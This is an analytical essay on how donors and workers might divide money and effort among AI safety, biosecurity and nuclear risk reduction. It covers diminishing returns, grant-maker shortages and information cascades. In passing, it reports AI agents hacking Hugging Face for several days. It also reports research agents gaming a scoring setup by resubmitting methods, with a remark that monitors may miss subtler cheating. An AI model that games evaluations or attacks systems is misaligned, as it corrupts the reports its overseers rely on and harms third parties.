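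The growth of AI safety since 2022 reduces the value of an extra dollar spent on it. If total spending reaches $15 billion before dangerous AI arrives, rather than the $3 billion the model assumed, an AI safety dollar is worth a fifth as much under logarithmic returns. Even with Ord's estimates, the average dollar spent on resilient foods would then be worth about as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

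A companion study, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), compared AI safety with planning for a disaster that shuts down electricity and industry. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated a 50% to 88% probability that the planning is more cost-effective, averaged over about $40 million of spending. They still concluded that AI safety is more important and should get more money in total. These conclusions are compatible because the next dollar can do the most good in a small cause that still deserves only a small share of all the money, since it runs out of excellent opportunities sooner.

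### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities compares existing funds, so its model assesses what grant-makers would buy with the next donation. In May 2026 the organization launched a pooled fund that splits donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The model behind the pooled fund estimates how much good each fund does in each future period, weights this by the donor's values, and lowers a fund's score as it receives more money.

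Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor who counts only humans, cares about the far future and is neutral about risk. For this donor, the biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund scores 1.11 × 10³¹. The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰, about a tenth as much. The model allocates a first $10 million entirely to biosecurity. It splits $100 million into $60 million for biosecurity and $40 million for nuclear work, with nothing for the AI fund.

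The example doesn't reduce the value of other work to allow for the possibility that AI will make it pointless. The pooled fund's inputs at launch included a 40% cut for this, which a staff member chose after informally asking people in the field, including some at AI companies. Applied to the example, a 40% cut would leave Sentinel Bio about six times ahead of the AI fund, and a 90% cut would make them equal. In the comments on the launch, Rethink Priorities staff said that raising the cut to 90% doesn't move much more money to AI, partly because the model also includes worldviews that avoid long shots.

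Risk attitudes have an even larger effect. Under one setting, which ignores or heavily discounts the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes, all three catastrophic-risk funds get negative scores and the whole $10 million goes to the global health charity GiveWell. The AI fund's score falls to −2.71 × 10³¹, about 50 times as far below zero as the other two. This suggests that the model gives substantial weight to the chance that AI grants backfire, for example by speeding up dangerous research or damaging the prospects of good policy. Someone who thinks careful grant-makers can avoid most such harm should expect a much higher score for AI safety.

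Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that nobody knows how to divide the total extinction risk between AI, biology and nuclear war, and that small changes in the shares can shift large parts of the allocation. The 1% gap between the biosecurity and nuclear funds is therefore not meaningful, and even the tenfold gap between these funds and AI could close. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, whose nuclear fund does so well in the example, though it says its analysis is independent. The model has guided little money so far. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first distribution of just over $700,000 across every cause it covers.

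Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons for not putting everything into AI: many AI projects are speculative, people are suffering now, and being even slightly risk-averse favours spreading the money. The last two depend on a donor's values. Only the first, a claim about tractability, is relevant to choosing which existential risk to work on.

### Is nuclear work neglected for a reason?

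A field's small budget can be a sign of poor returns as well as of untapped opportunities. In nuclear risk, governments own the weapons, keep the war plans secret and negotiate the treaties. If outsiders can do little about any of this, the field's private budget is small because sensible funders tried nuclear work, saw poor returns and left. MacArthur's outside evaluation gives this concern some support. If nuclear work were a tenth as tractable as AI safety, AI safety's lead under logarithmic returns would grow from threefold to thirtyfold.

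The Nunn–Lugar programme is the best counter-example. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the warheads on their territory, and the wider programme later helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Private money helped start the programme. The Carnegie Corporation paid for research at Harvard, by Ashton Carter and others, on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal, and its president, David Hamburg, brought the researchers together with the two senators.

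The value of such grants comes from the government money they move. Suppose, for illustration, that $2 million of research and meetings raised the chance of the $400 million programme by 10 percentage points. Each private dollar would then have moved, on average, $20 of public money to urgent work. But people remember Nunn–Lugar because it succeeded, and they rarely hear about the briefings that senators ignored. The Soviet collapse was also an unusual opportunity, and the senators might have acted without Carnegie.

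The case fits a field with low returns in most years and very high returns in a few. If an opening comes in one year out of twenty, and a dollar does 100 times as much good then as in an ordinary year, money spread evenly over the twenty years does about six times as much good per dollar as money spent in an ordinary year. A funder who judges the field by a quiet decade will underrate it. But the field needs experts in place before the opening comes, as Carter's group was, to benefit from it.

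It helps to ask why nobody else funds the work. Denkenberger and colleagues note that companies making protein from bacteria serve ordinary markets, and that disaster agencies plan for smaller emergencies. Neither reason bears on whether preparation would succeed, so the neglect is a real opportunity. Nuclear policy is a mixed case because foundations left partly over doubts that grants had worked.

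Assuming equal tractability also favours AI safety. In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, doubling the work averts only 3% of bad outcomes, while Kwa's baseline for a typical problem is 10%. If the figure were 10% for nuclear work and 3% for AI safety, AI safety's threefold lead would disappear. On Ord's figures, biosecurity could be less than half as tractable as AI safety and still tie with it. This is more plausible because engineers already know how to make masks and clean indoor air, while nobody knows whether current alignment methods will work on much more capable systems.

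### How much money a lead in stakes can withstand

People who put AI first can accept this arithmetic and still argue that Ord's stakes ratio is too low. If AI matters 30 or 100 times as much as the alternatives, they say, no plausible increase in AI safety funding will make an extra dollar do more good elsewhere. The break-even formula shows when they are right. The table gives the yearly AI safety funding at which an extra dollar there stops doing more good than one spent on biosecurity, if biosecurity funding stays at $150 million.

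| Stakes ratio, AI to biosecurity | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.35 billion | $450 million | $310 million |
| 30 | $135 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 100 | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $3.2 billion |

If Anthropic's donors gave AI safety $5 billion a year, the field would have about $6 billion. To keep its lead, AI safety would then need a stakes ratio above 6 at η = 0.5, above 40 at η = 1 and above 250 at η = 1.5. Cotra's range of 7 to 30 is high enough only at η = 0.5. So the reply is strong if you expect new lines of AI safety research to keep opening up, but weak if you think the field is already short of good projects.

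In the table, only AI safety funding grows, but Coefficient Giving has been raising its AI safety and biosecurity budgets at about the same rate. If other donors do the same, the funding ratio stays at about 6.7, and under logarithmic returns AI safety stays ahead at any funding level if the stakes ratio is above 6.7. Its lead over nuclear work would keep shrinking, because nuclear work has no comparable new donors. With Ord's stakes ratio of 100 and nuclear philanthropy at $30 million, that lead would disappear once AI safety funding reached $3 billion a year.

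Lifland's argument that AI is the main determinant of the future, good or bad, can also raise the stakes ratio. On Ord's figures, the ratio would have to rise from 3 to 6.7 for AI safety to match biosecurity. Steering good AI outcomes towards better ones would then have to be worth about 1.2 times as much as preventing AI catastrophe, and the same dollar would have to do both. This is not an extreme claim, but the extra value comes only from work that improves good outcomes. A grant for detecting deception in models mostly prevents catastrophe, so it gets little of that value.

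A deadline can also preserve the lead. If Anthropic's donors spread their gifts evenly over ten years and the decisive period ends after three, only about 30% of the gifts count towards R.

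## How to tell whether returns in AI safety have fallen

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes haven't changed, the next dollar would do about a sixth as much good as it did then. With η = 0.5 instead, it would do about 40% as much. Both estimates come from a formula, so a donor also needs to know whether anyone in the field has seen such a fall.

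Nobody can directly observe whether returns have fallen, because reductions in existential risk are so hard to measure. A donor can only look for the usual signs that a field has more money than good uses for it.

### Signs of crowding

| Sign | Where to look | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A lower funding bar | Funders' statements, and projects that win money after an earlier rejection | The stakes have risen, so weaker projects are now worth funding |
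| Duplicated projects | Grant databases and lists of organisations | Rival teams check each other's results |
| Weaker grantees | Work published from recent grants, and the later careers of trainees | New teams need time to learn |
| Rising pay for the same work | Grant budgets and job adverts | Higher pay attracts people who would otherwise work elsewhere |

The clearest change is in costs. If the number of staff outside governments and companies grows by 21% to 40% in 2026, spending from Coefficient Giving's grants will be roughly $560,000 to $650,000 per person, up from about $300,000 in 2025. Some of the increase pays for computing, which can make each researcher more productive, but a raise for someone who would have done the same job anyway adds nothing to the work.

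Evidence on the other signs is thinner. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", which suggests that it hasn't run out of things to fund, though a shortage of staff could also explain the refusals. On duplication, *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a 2025 review by Dickens for Rethink Priorities, identified 77 organisations across 34 areas. That is only about two per area, but the review came before the growth of 2026.

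The quality of grantees is even harder to judge. MATS reports placing about 80% of its alumni in the field, but when funders are paying for many new jobs, that rate can stay high even if the average trainee gets weaker.

### Three times the grants at the same quality

The main evidence against a fall comes from Jake Mendel, a grant-maker on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Mendel wrote that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make more than $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled too. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so that it had tripled the money going to its best grants as well as to its marginal ones. Spending growth of this size would have cut the value of the marginal grant by about 70% if η were 1, and by nearly half if η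 were 0.5.

Mendel's account of his job explains how quality could hold up. A small team can only fund the best opportunities it has found, so he spends most of his time looking for better proposals, for example by pitching research topics to promising scientists. One researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million, and they founded Theorem, which develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

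A colleague of Mendel's added that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else there knew those subjects as well. She expected new grant-makers to open up other neglected areas in the same way. If she is right, the field resembles a set of small areas, each with its own returns curve, and most of them are still near the start of that curve.

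But Mendel's claim covers only part of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding. The organisation's other AI safety commitments, mostly to security and field-building, rose from $122 million to $194 million and were the larger group in both years.

The team was also judging its own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced results, and Mendel was writing to recruit new colleagues. A commenter on his post thought that most of the funder's grant-makers didn't understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem well enough to fund good work on it. Someone who agrees could accept that quality stayed the same and still think it was low in both years.

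Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a different claim, that it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, its main funder. It gives four reasons:

- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Policy groups are more persuasive when their donors fit their political setting. A European group benefits from European money.
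- Other funders can notice opportunities that Coefficient Giving has missed. It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety work.
- The whole field is small relative to the risk.

The second reason has a measurable effect. Many grantees don't want a single donor to provide most of their budget, so an extra dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another.

The fourth reason can't explain the gap, because it applies equally to Good Ventures' own grants. The first three can, and they describe limits on one donor. A two- to fivefold gap is therefore compatible with returns having fallen in the parts of the field that Good Ventures can fund, while other projects remain short of money. At η = 1 and with equal stakes, this gap would mean that those other projects have between a fifth and a half as much funding. The claim dates from October 2025, before the largest increases,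 and was made to attract donors. Coefficient Giving offers this advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, and smaller donors may struggle to find the same opportunities.

### Too few people to give the money away

Mendel's team tripled its staff and its grants at the same time, so his evidence can't show what would have happened if only the money had grown. In much of the field, money is growing faster than the number of people who can direct it. According to a rough estimate from March 2026, made in about 20 minutes, the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if team leaders and advisers are included. If grants totaled $1 billion a year, 30 to 60 people would each direct $17 million to $33 million.

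A simple production function shows why the mix matters. Let M be the money available in a year, G the number of grant-makers, and V the value of the grants they make:

$$V = A\,M^{a}\,G^{1-a}$$

A is a constant, and a lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both money and staff doubles V, as Mendel's experience suggests. If a = 0.5 and money quadruples while staff stays the same, V only doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much, and the next grant-maker is worth twice as much. The same applies to any scarce role. If a field has plenty of researchers but few people able to manage them, money for more researchers will achieve little and a good manager will achieve a lot.

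The model is smoother than real life, where a proposal that nobody has time to read gets no funding. Current and former grant-makers say they have rejected or delayed plausible proposals for lack of time. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free its staff to create new projects, and says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact. Many of the people who report this shortage are recruiting, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

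A part-time grant-maker at another fund raised a good objection. He named five well-known organisations that could each use an extra $10 million, and asked why anyone would leave money idle for lack of staff. The reply was that an organisation may want more donors so that it can be independent, may have projects that would do some good but fall below the funder's bar, or may be waiting for a review. Some of these are real gaps that a donor could fill with very little investigation. In others, the money is available but the grantee doesn't want it from that source.

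Funders have also found ways to move more money with the same staff. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A $20 million grant doesn't take 20 times as long to investigate as a $1 million grant, so larger grants ease the staff shortage. But they also direct more money to organisations that are already well known, and each dollar gets less scrutiny.

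Other funders are growing at a similar speed. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, to $266 million. The shortage of grant-makers clearly hasn't stopped funders from giving out money, but the money may still not do much good, since recipients are themselves short of managers, office space and experienced researchers.

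Coefficient Giving expects this problem to grow. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A funder that accepts this argument and expects a large inflow should therefore expect returns to fall. For a charity that expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would increase funding by 10% this year or 1% next year. If returns are logarithmic, the gift does about ten times as much good this year.

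### The FTX collapse

The inflow can also reverse. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a large new funder of work on catastrophic risks in 2022. By that September, FTX's foundation had given out about $160 million, perhaps half or more of it to work meant to protect the long-term future. When the exchange failed in November, the fund's leaders resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million had gone to Longview and that the status of all the fund's grants was unclear.

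Other funders could not simply fill the gap. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would temporarily pause most new grants aimed at the long-term future, though it would still honour its commitments, protect its main grantees from serious disruption, and consider urgent requests. He also said it would have to raise its funding bar because a fall in Meta's share price had reduced its main donors' wealth and because the community it supported had grown.

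This is one of the few times outsiders could see the funding bar move. When money became scarce relative to good proposals, the weakest projects lost their funding first, as one would expect if returns diminish. Conversely, an inflow as large as the one in 2026 probably leads funders to support projects they would have refused in 2023.

The collapse affected donors and workers differently. Donors who still had money at the end of 2022 could do more good with it than a few months earlier, because so many projects had lost their funding. People who had left jobs to start AI safety organisations faced a higher bar and more competition for funding. One observer guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career changes that were hard to undo. Workers who assume this year's funding will last take the same risk with Anthropic's donations, though Anthropic is a very different company. A cautious worker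 would check how many years of funding a new employer already has in the bank.

### Rising stakes

Funding for AI safety and the danger from AI have both grown. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents carried out a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that lasted several days. Someone who concludes from this that loss of control over AI is twice as likely would double S, which would cancel the effect of a doubling in resources under logarithmic returns. Cancelling the whole sixfold growth in resources since 2024 would take a sixfold rise in S. A person who already put the risk at 20% can't raise that probability sixfold, so some of the increase would have to come from better tractability, for instance because real incidents give researchers something concrete to study.

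Higher stakes don't always favour AI safety over other causes. Coefficient Giving cites a survey of experts and forecasters who estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain tests. Frontier models reached some of those abilities within months. A donor who raises S for AI safety because of the hack should also raise it for biosecurity because of these results.

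### Buying research with computing power

If computers can do some of the work of researchers, funders can buy safety research without waiting for people to train. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of AI misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way to train a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with the others.

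The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method had closed. It combined three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one of them gave zero. The evaluators rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one test hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

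For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each proposal. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training, while one eight-hour proposal cost $1,200.

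The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which sells the model the agents used. Their monitors also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the monitors might miss more determined cheating.

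A second experiment was closer to training a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training data. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The agents can work on a failure only if someone has noticed it and worked out how to measure it. Chen and colleagues add that the worst failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. The agents also tended to duplicate one another's work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same basic approach, although scores kept rising.

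So extra computing should slow the fall in returns for work on known, measurable failures, and a donor could use a lower η there than for work that depends on scarce experts. For a researcher, the effect is the opposite: proposing fixes for failures that already have good tests is becoming less valuable, because an agent can do much of it for a few dollars an hour. Agents can't start until someone has discovered a failure and built a reliable test for it, so that work is becoming more valuable.

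### Research and political advocacy

Averages for the whole field hide differences between its parts. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an EA Forum post, argues that research is well funded and political advocacy is badly underfunded. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000. In contrast, MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and the research organisation FAR.AI raised more than $30 million.

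American tax law partly explains the difference. Donations to ordinary charities are tax-deductible, but those charities can do only limited lobbying. Groups known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby as much as they like, but their donors get no deduction. In the post's example, a donor earning $5 million gives $1 million to a charity, which costs the donor about $659,000 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give only $659,000 to a lobbying group, so the group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

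Industry lobbying affects the value of safety lobbying, even though it isn't part of the resources working on AI safety. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent, and that industry spends $100 million. The safety side's first $1 million raises its chance by about 1 percentage point. After it has spent $10 million, another million still adds 0.8 points, but at $100 million it adds only 0.25. Returns fall slowly while the safety side spends far less than industry. The model overstates the opposition, because much of the industry's lobbying probably concerns other matters, and real politics doesn't follow such a simple rule.

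Commenters corrected parts of the argument. The writer had found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but one reader listed five more worth over $1 million each. The writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but pointed out that the recipients were all charities. Another commenter thought the real divide was between research and advocacy, regardless of tax status, because charities that campaign on AI risk are also short of money. He added that outsiders struggle to tell which lobbyists do good work. Dickens also found advocacy and communication neglected.

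The gap has started to close. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation, on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million more came from anonymous donors. The $20 million alone is about 65 times what the largest safety lobbying group spent in 2025. A donor who relies on the 2025 figures could therefore greatly overestimate how neglected the field is now, though a group opposed to Anthropic's interests may receive none of this money.

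The post's best argument is that companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it. But advocacy also depends on research, because legislators can't require a safety test that no one has invented. Research and advocacy are therefore each worth more when the other is well supplied, just as money is worth more when there are enough grant-makers.

### How far the next dollar has probably fallen

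The evidence is weak overall. Nearly all of it comes from funders, their employees or people seeking donations. Mendel's claim is the most direct, but it covers only the period up to the end of 2025. Several people report a shortage of grant-makers, but they work closely together and may be repeating one another. The estimate of 30 to 60 people is little more than a guess. The automated research study is the only controlled experiment, and it measured only one kind of work.

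If returns held steady through 2025 and fell in 2026 with η between 0.5 and 1, the next dollar would now do about 35% to 60% as much good as in 2024. Rising stakes could offset some of the fall, and badly overstretched grantees could make it larger. Compared with a field whose returns hadn't changed, a twofold lead for AI safety would disappear if its returns fell to 35% of their 2024 level and shrink to 1.2 if they fell to 60%. A tenfold lead would shrink to between 3.5 and 6. Nuclear work is probably such a field, but biosecurity isn't, because Coefficient Giving has expanded biosecurity funding almost as fast as AI safety funding.

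Coefficient Giving could improve on this guess at little cost by asking outside reviewers to score a random sample of its 2024 and 2026 grants without telling them the dates or amounts.

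## How to allow for what everyone else will do

If the next dollar for AI safety now does 35% to 60% as much good as it did in 2024, some donors and workers should probably look elsewhere. But if they all do, AI safety will become the neglected field. Each person's best choice therefore depends on how many others are about to make the same one. A natural starting point is how a whole community would divide its money and workers if it could plan together.

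### The best split for a community

Suppose 1,000 workers divide themselves between two problems, A and B, and A's stakes are three times B's. Whenever the next worker would do more good in A than in B, somebody in B should move. The split is best when no move helps, which happens when marginal values are equal. With N workers and any number of problems, the number who should work on problem i is:

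$$R_i=N\times\frac{S_i^{1/\eta}}{\sum_j S_j^{1/\eta}}$$

For two problems this is the break-even formula for donations, with people in place of dollars.

| η | Workers on A | Workers on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 |
| 1 | 750 | 250 |
| 2 | 634 | 366 |

Under logarithmic returns (η = 1), the split of workers matches the stakes, three to one. When marginal value falls more slowly, A stays productive for longer and gets a larger share of the workers.

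The advice "everyone should work on the most important problem" uses a ranking of problems to direct 1,000 people. Under logarithmic returns, splitting them 990 to 10 does only as much good as splitting 550 people three to one, so the community wastes the work of nearly half its people.

At η = 0.5 the same advice loses little, because 1,000 workers who all choose A do as much good as 900 split in the best way. It is also nearly right when A's lead is very large. With stakes of 30 to 1 and logarithmic returns, 968 of the 1,000 should work on A. The advice can be exactly right for a small group. If 950 people have already split 700 to 250, the next 50 should all join A. So a career adviser with 50 readers can tell all of them to work on A, but one with 500 readers can't.

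Uncertainty about the stakes is not in itself a reason to spread out. If A is equally likely to matter five times as much as B or the same as B, the community should divide itself as if A mattered three times as much, because the good done is proportional to S. Diminishing returns justify having 250 people work on B.

The table applies the formula to the roughly $1 billion of private money that the three fields are spending in 2026, using Ord's risk estimates and assuming equal tractability.

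| | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of actual spending | $790 million | $180 million | $35 million |
| Best split, η = 0.5 | $904 million | $101 million | $0.1 million |
| Best split, η = 1 | $748 million | $249 million | $8 million |
| Best split, η = 1.5 | $658 million | $316 million | $31 million |

Actual spending is fairly close to the logarithmic split, though biosecurity is about $70 million short. The split gives nuclear work $8 million, which would pay for about 25 people. That is too few to sustain a field, so the formula is unreliable for a problem with such a small share. Under Cotra's estimates, AI safety is the underfunded one, because it would get between $850 million and $940 million of the $970 million for AI safety and biosecurity. The match with Ord's figures is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because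 many of the donors have read Ord's book or taken advice from people who have.

### How a herd forms

People choose fields partly by looking at the evidence and partly by looking at what others chose. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Then 99 of them receive private tips favouring B, but the one diner with a tip for A chooses first. The next diner infers that tip from the first diner's choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she falls back on the slight initial preference and goes to A. The people behind her learn nothing from her choice, and all 100 eat at the worse restaurant.

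Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this happens. Their model fits career choice. Suppose AI safety and biosecurity are equally likely to be the better field to join, and each person's own research points to the right one 70% of the time. People choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

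1. Ann's research favours AI safety, so she joins it.
2. Bob can infer what Ann found. If his research agrees, he joins AI safety too. If it favours biosecurity, the two findings cancel and he tosses a coin. He ends up in AI safety.
3. Carol sees two people in AI safety. She would see this 59.5% of the time if AI safety were the better field and 19.5% of the time if it weren't, so the odds are about 3 to 1 in its favour. Her own research favours biosecurity, which shifts the odds by 7 to 3 the other way. They are still 1.3 to 1 for AI safety, and she joins it.
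4. Dan knows that Carol would have joined whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

This is an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own information because earlier choices outweigh it. After two people have chosen, there is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun, and a cascade ends on the right field about 75% of the time. Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the crowd adds about 5 percentage points. If people could read each other's research instead, almost all of them would end up in the right field.

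If 1,000 people joined AI safety the way Dan did, their choices are no stronger as evidence than Ann's and Bob's, which give odds of 3 to 1.

Respected advisers can make this worse. If Ann's research were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob and all the others would always copy her. The whole community would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without a leader. People gain from following an adviser only if the adviser is considerably better informed than they are.

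Cascades are also easy to break. Bikhchandani and his co-authors showed that a public finding can be enough to make the next person use her own judgment again, even if it is slightly less reliable than one person's private research. A donor who doubts the consensus may therefore do a lot of good by funding and publishing one careful, independent comparison of the fields.

### Where the herd model fits

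The hundredth worker to join a field does less good than the first, whereas a restaurant is as good for the hundredth diner as for the first. Suppose either AI or biosecurity has three times the stakes of the other, and a cascade leaves everyone 75% sure it is AI. If the smaller problem's stakes are 1, the expected stakes are 2.5 for AI and 1.5 for biosecurity. Under logarithmic returns, people who allow for crowding should stop joining AI safety once it has 625 of the 1,000 workers. If the herd grows far beyond that, there must be some other cause, such as people neglecting diminishing returns.

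Banerjee considered rewards that fall as more people choose the same option, and extra rewards for being first. Both weaken herding but don't necessarily end it, while rewards that rise with the size of the crowd strengthen it. In AI safety, some rewards fall and others rise as the field grows. Each extra worker does less good, but the field offers more jobs, colleagues and recognition. A worker who partly wants those has a reason to follow the crowd even after another worker would do more good elsewhere.

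The model also assumes that people see each other's choices but not their reasons. Effective altruists publish their reasons at length, which should make cascades rarer. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, describes a common mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat opinions from one source as independent. A reader would make this mistake by counting ten essays that all rely on Ord's estimates as ten independent estimates. In some models, people who make this mistake become more and more confident in a wrong answer.

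Research also takes time. In the review's simplest model where investigating takes effort, only the first person to choose investigates, however little effort it takes, because copying others takes none and is just as accurate. Comparing three existential risks properly takes months, so most newcomers probably copy to some extent.

Donors can reveal more of what they believe than workers can, because a donor can split a gift 60 to 40 while a worker picks one job. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that finely graded choices usually prevent cascades because a small change in belief produces a visible change in behaviour. Published splits from many donors would be better evidence than a count of the people working in each field.

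### What philosophers of science found about dividing labour

Scientists face a similar problem when one method looks best but a rival also deserves some effort. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) compared scientists who want the truth with scientists who want the credit. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose 100 people can each use either of two methods to solve a problem. Method A has a 60% chance of success if all 100 people use it and a 54% chance if 60 do. Method B has a 36% chance if 40 people use it and a 3% chance if one does.

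If all 100 people want to find the truth and each joins the method more likely to work, they all join A. If they want credit instead, each joins the method that gives them the best chance of winning it. That chance is 0.6% for each person when everyone is on A, and 3% for someone working alone on B. People therefore switch until 60 are on A and 40 are on B, where each has a 0.9% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, seeking credit raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 71%.

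Michael Strevens (2003) applied this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He argued that the rule suits society, since making the same discovery again adds very little.

These arguments apply best within a field and poorly between fields. Interpretability and methods for containing untrustworthy AI are partly alternative routes to the same goal, so a few people should pursue whichever looks less promising. But a reliable way to align AI wouldn't remove the danger from an engineered virus, so biosecurity isn't a backup plan for AI safety, and the case for staffing both rests on diminishing returns. Nobody wins a prize for preventing a catastrophe. Workers are instead rewarded with salaries and status, and the highest salaries are at the big AI companies, so ambition pushes people towards work that many others already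 do.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists moving around a grid where each square represented a research approach and its height showed the approach's importance. Followers copied approaches that others had tried nearby, while mavericks avoided them. Mavericks did best at finding the peaks, and adding a few to a population of followers improved its results. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) later traced these conclusions to errors in the study and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015) found some of the modelling choices implausible and built a version in which explorers and followers gained from working alongside each other.

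In every version of the simulation, scientists can see how high they have climbed. People who work on existential risk can't, because nobody observes the catastrophes they prevent. A maverick who leaves AI safety for nuclear policy would have no way to tell whether they were on a peak or in a valley, and neither would the people deciding whether to follow. So the simulations give little support to general advice to be contrarian.

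### When going against the crowd pays

A better test is to compare how much good one more worker would do in each field. If the 1,000 workers in the earlier example, with stakes of three to one and logarithmic returns, have split 850 to 150, one more worker does 1.9 times as much good in B as in A, so moving to B is a good idea. The best outcome is for 100 people to move.

Suppose the figures come out once a year, and 300 people move after reading them. The split becomes 550 to 450, and an extra worker now does about 2.5 times as much good in A as in B. The move reduces the good the community does from the equivalent of 967 well-divided workers to 918. If more than about 220 people move, the community does less good than if nobody had moved. If another 300 people move back after seeing next year's figures, the split returns to 850 to 150.

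Each of the 300 calculated correctly from the same outdated number. They could have avoided the overshoot without talking to each other if each had moved with a probability of one in three. About 100 would then have moved, almost always between 80 and 120. This requires estimating how many others are considering the move, which is hard, but even a rough guess is better than assuming that nobody else is.

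Entering a neglected field is most valuable when others are slow to respond, because even an obvious gap may then stay open for years. Nuclear philanthropy looks like this, since little new money has replaced the MacArthur Foundation's. Entry is also valuable when most people rely on one source of advice and a newcomer has good reason to think that source is wrong. It is least valuable when many funders have recently decided that the field is neglected. Biosecurity may be approaching that point, as Coefficient Giving's budget for it has grown five- or sixfold in two years. Someone who plans to retrain for biosecurity should take into account the people and money already on their way.

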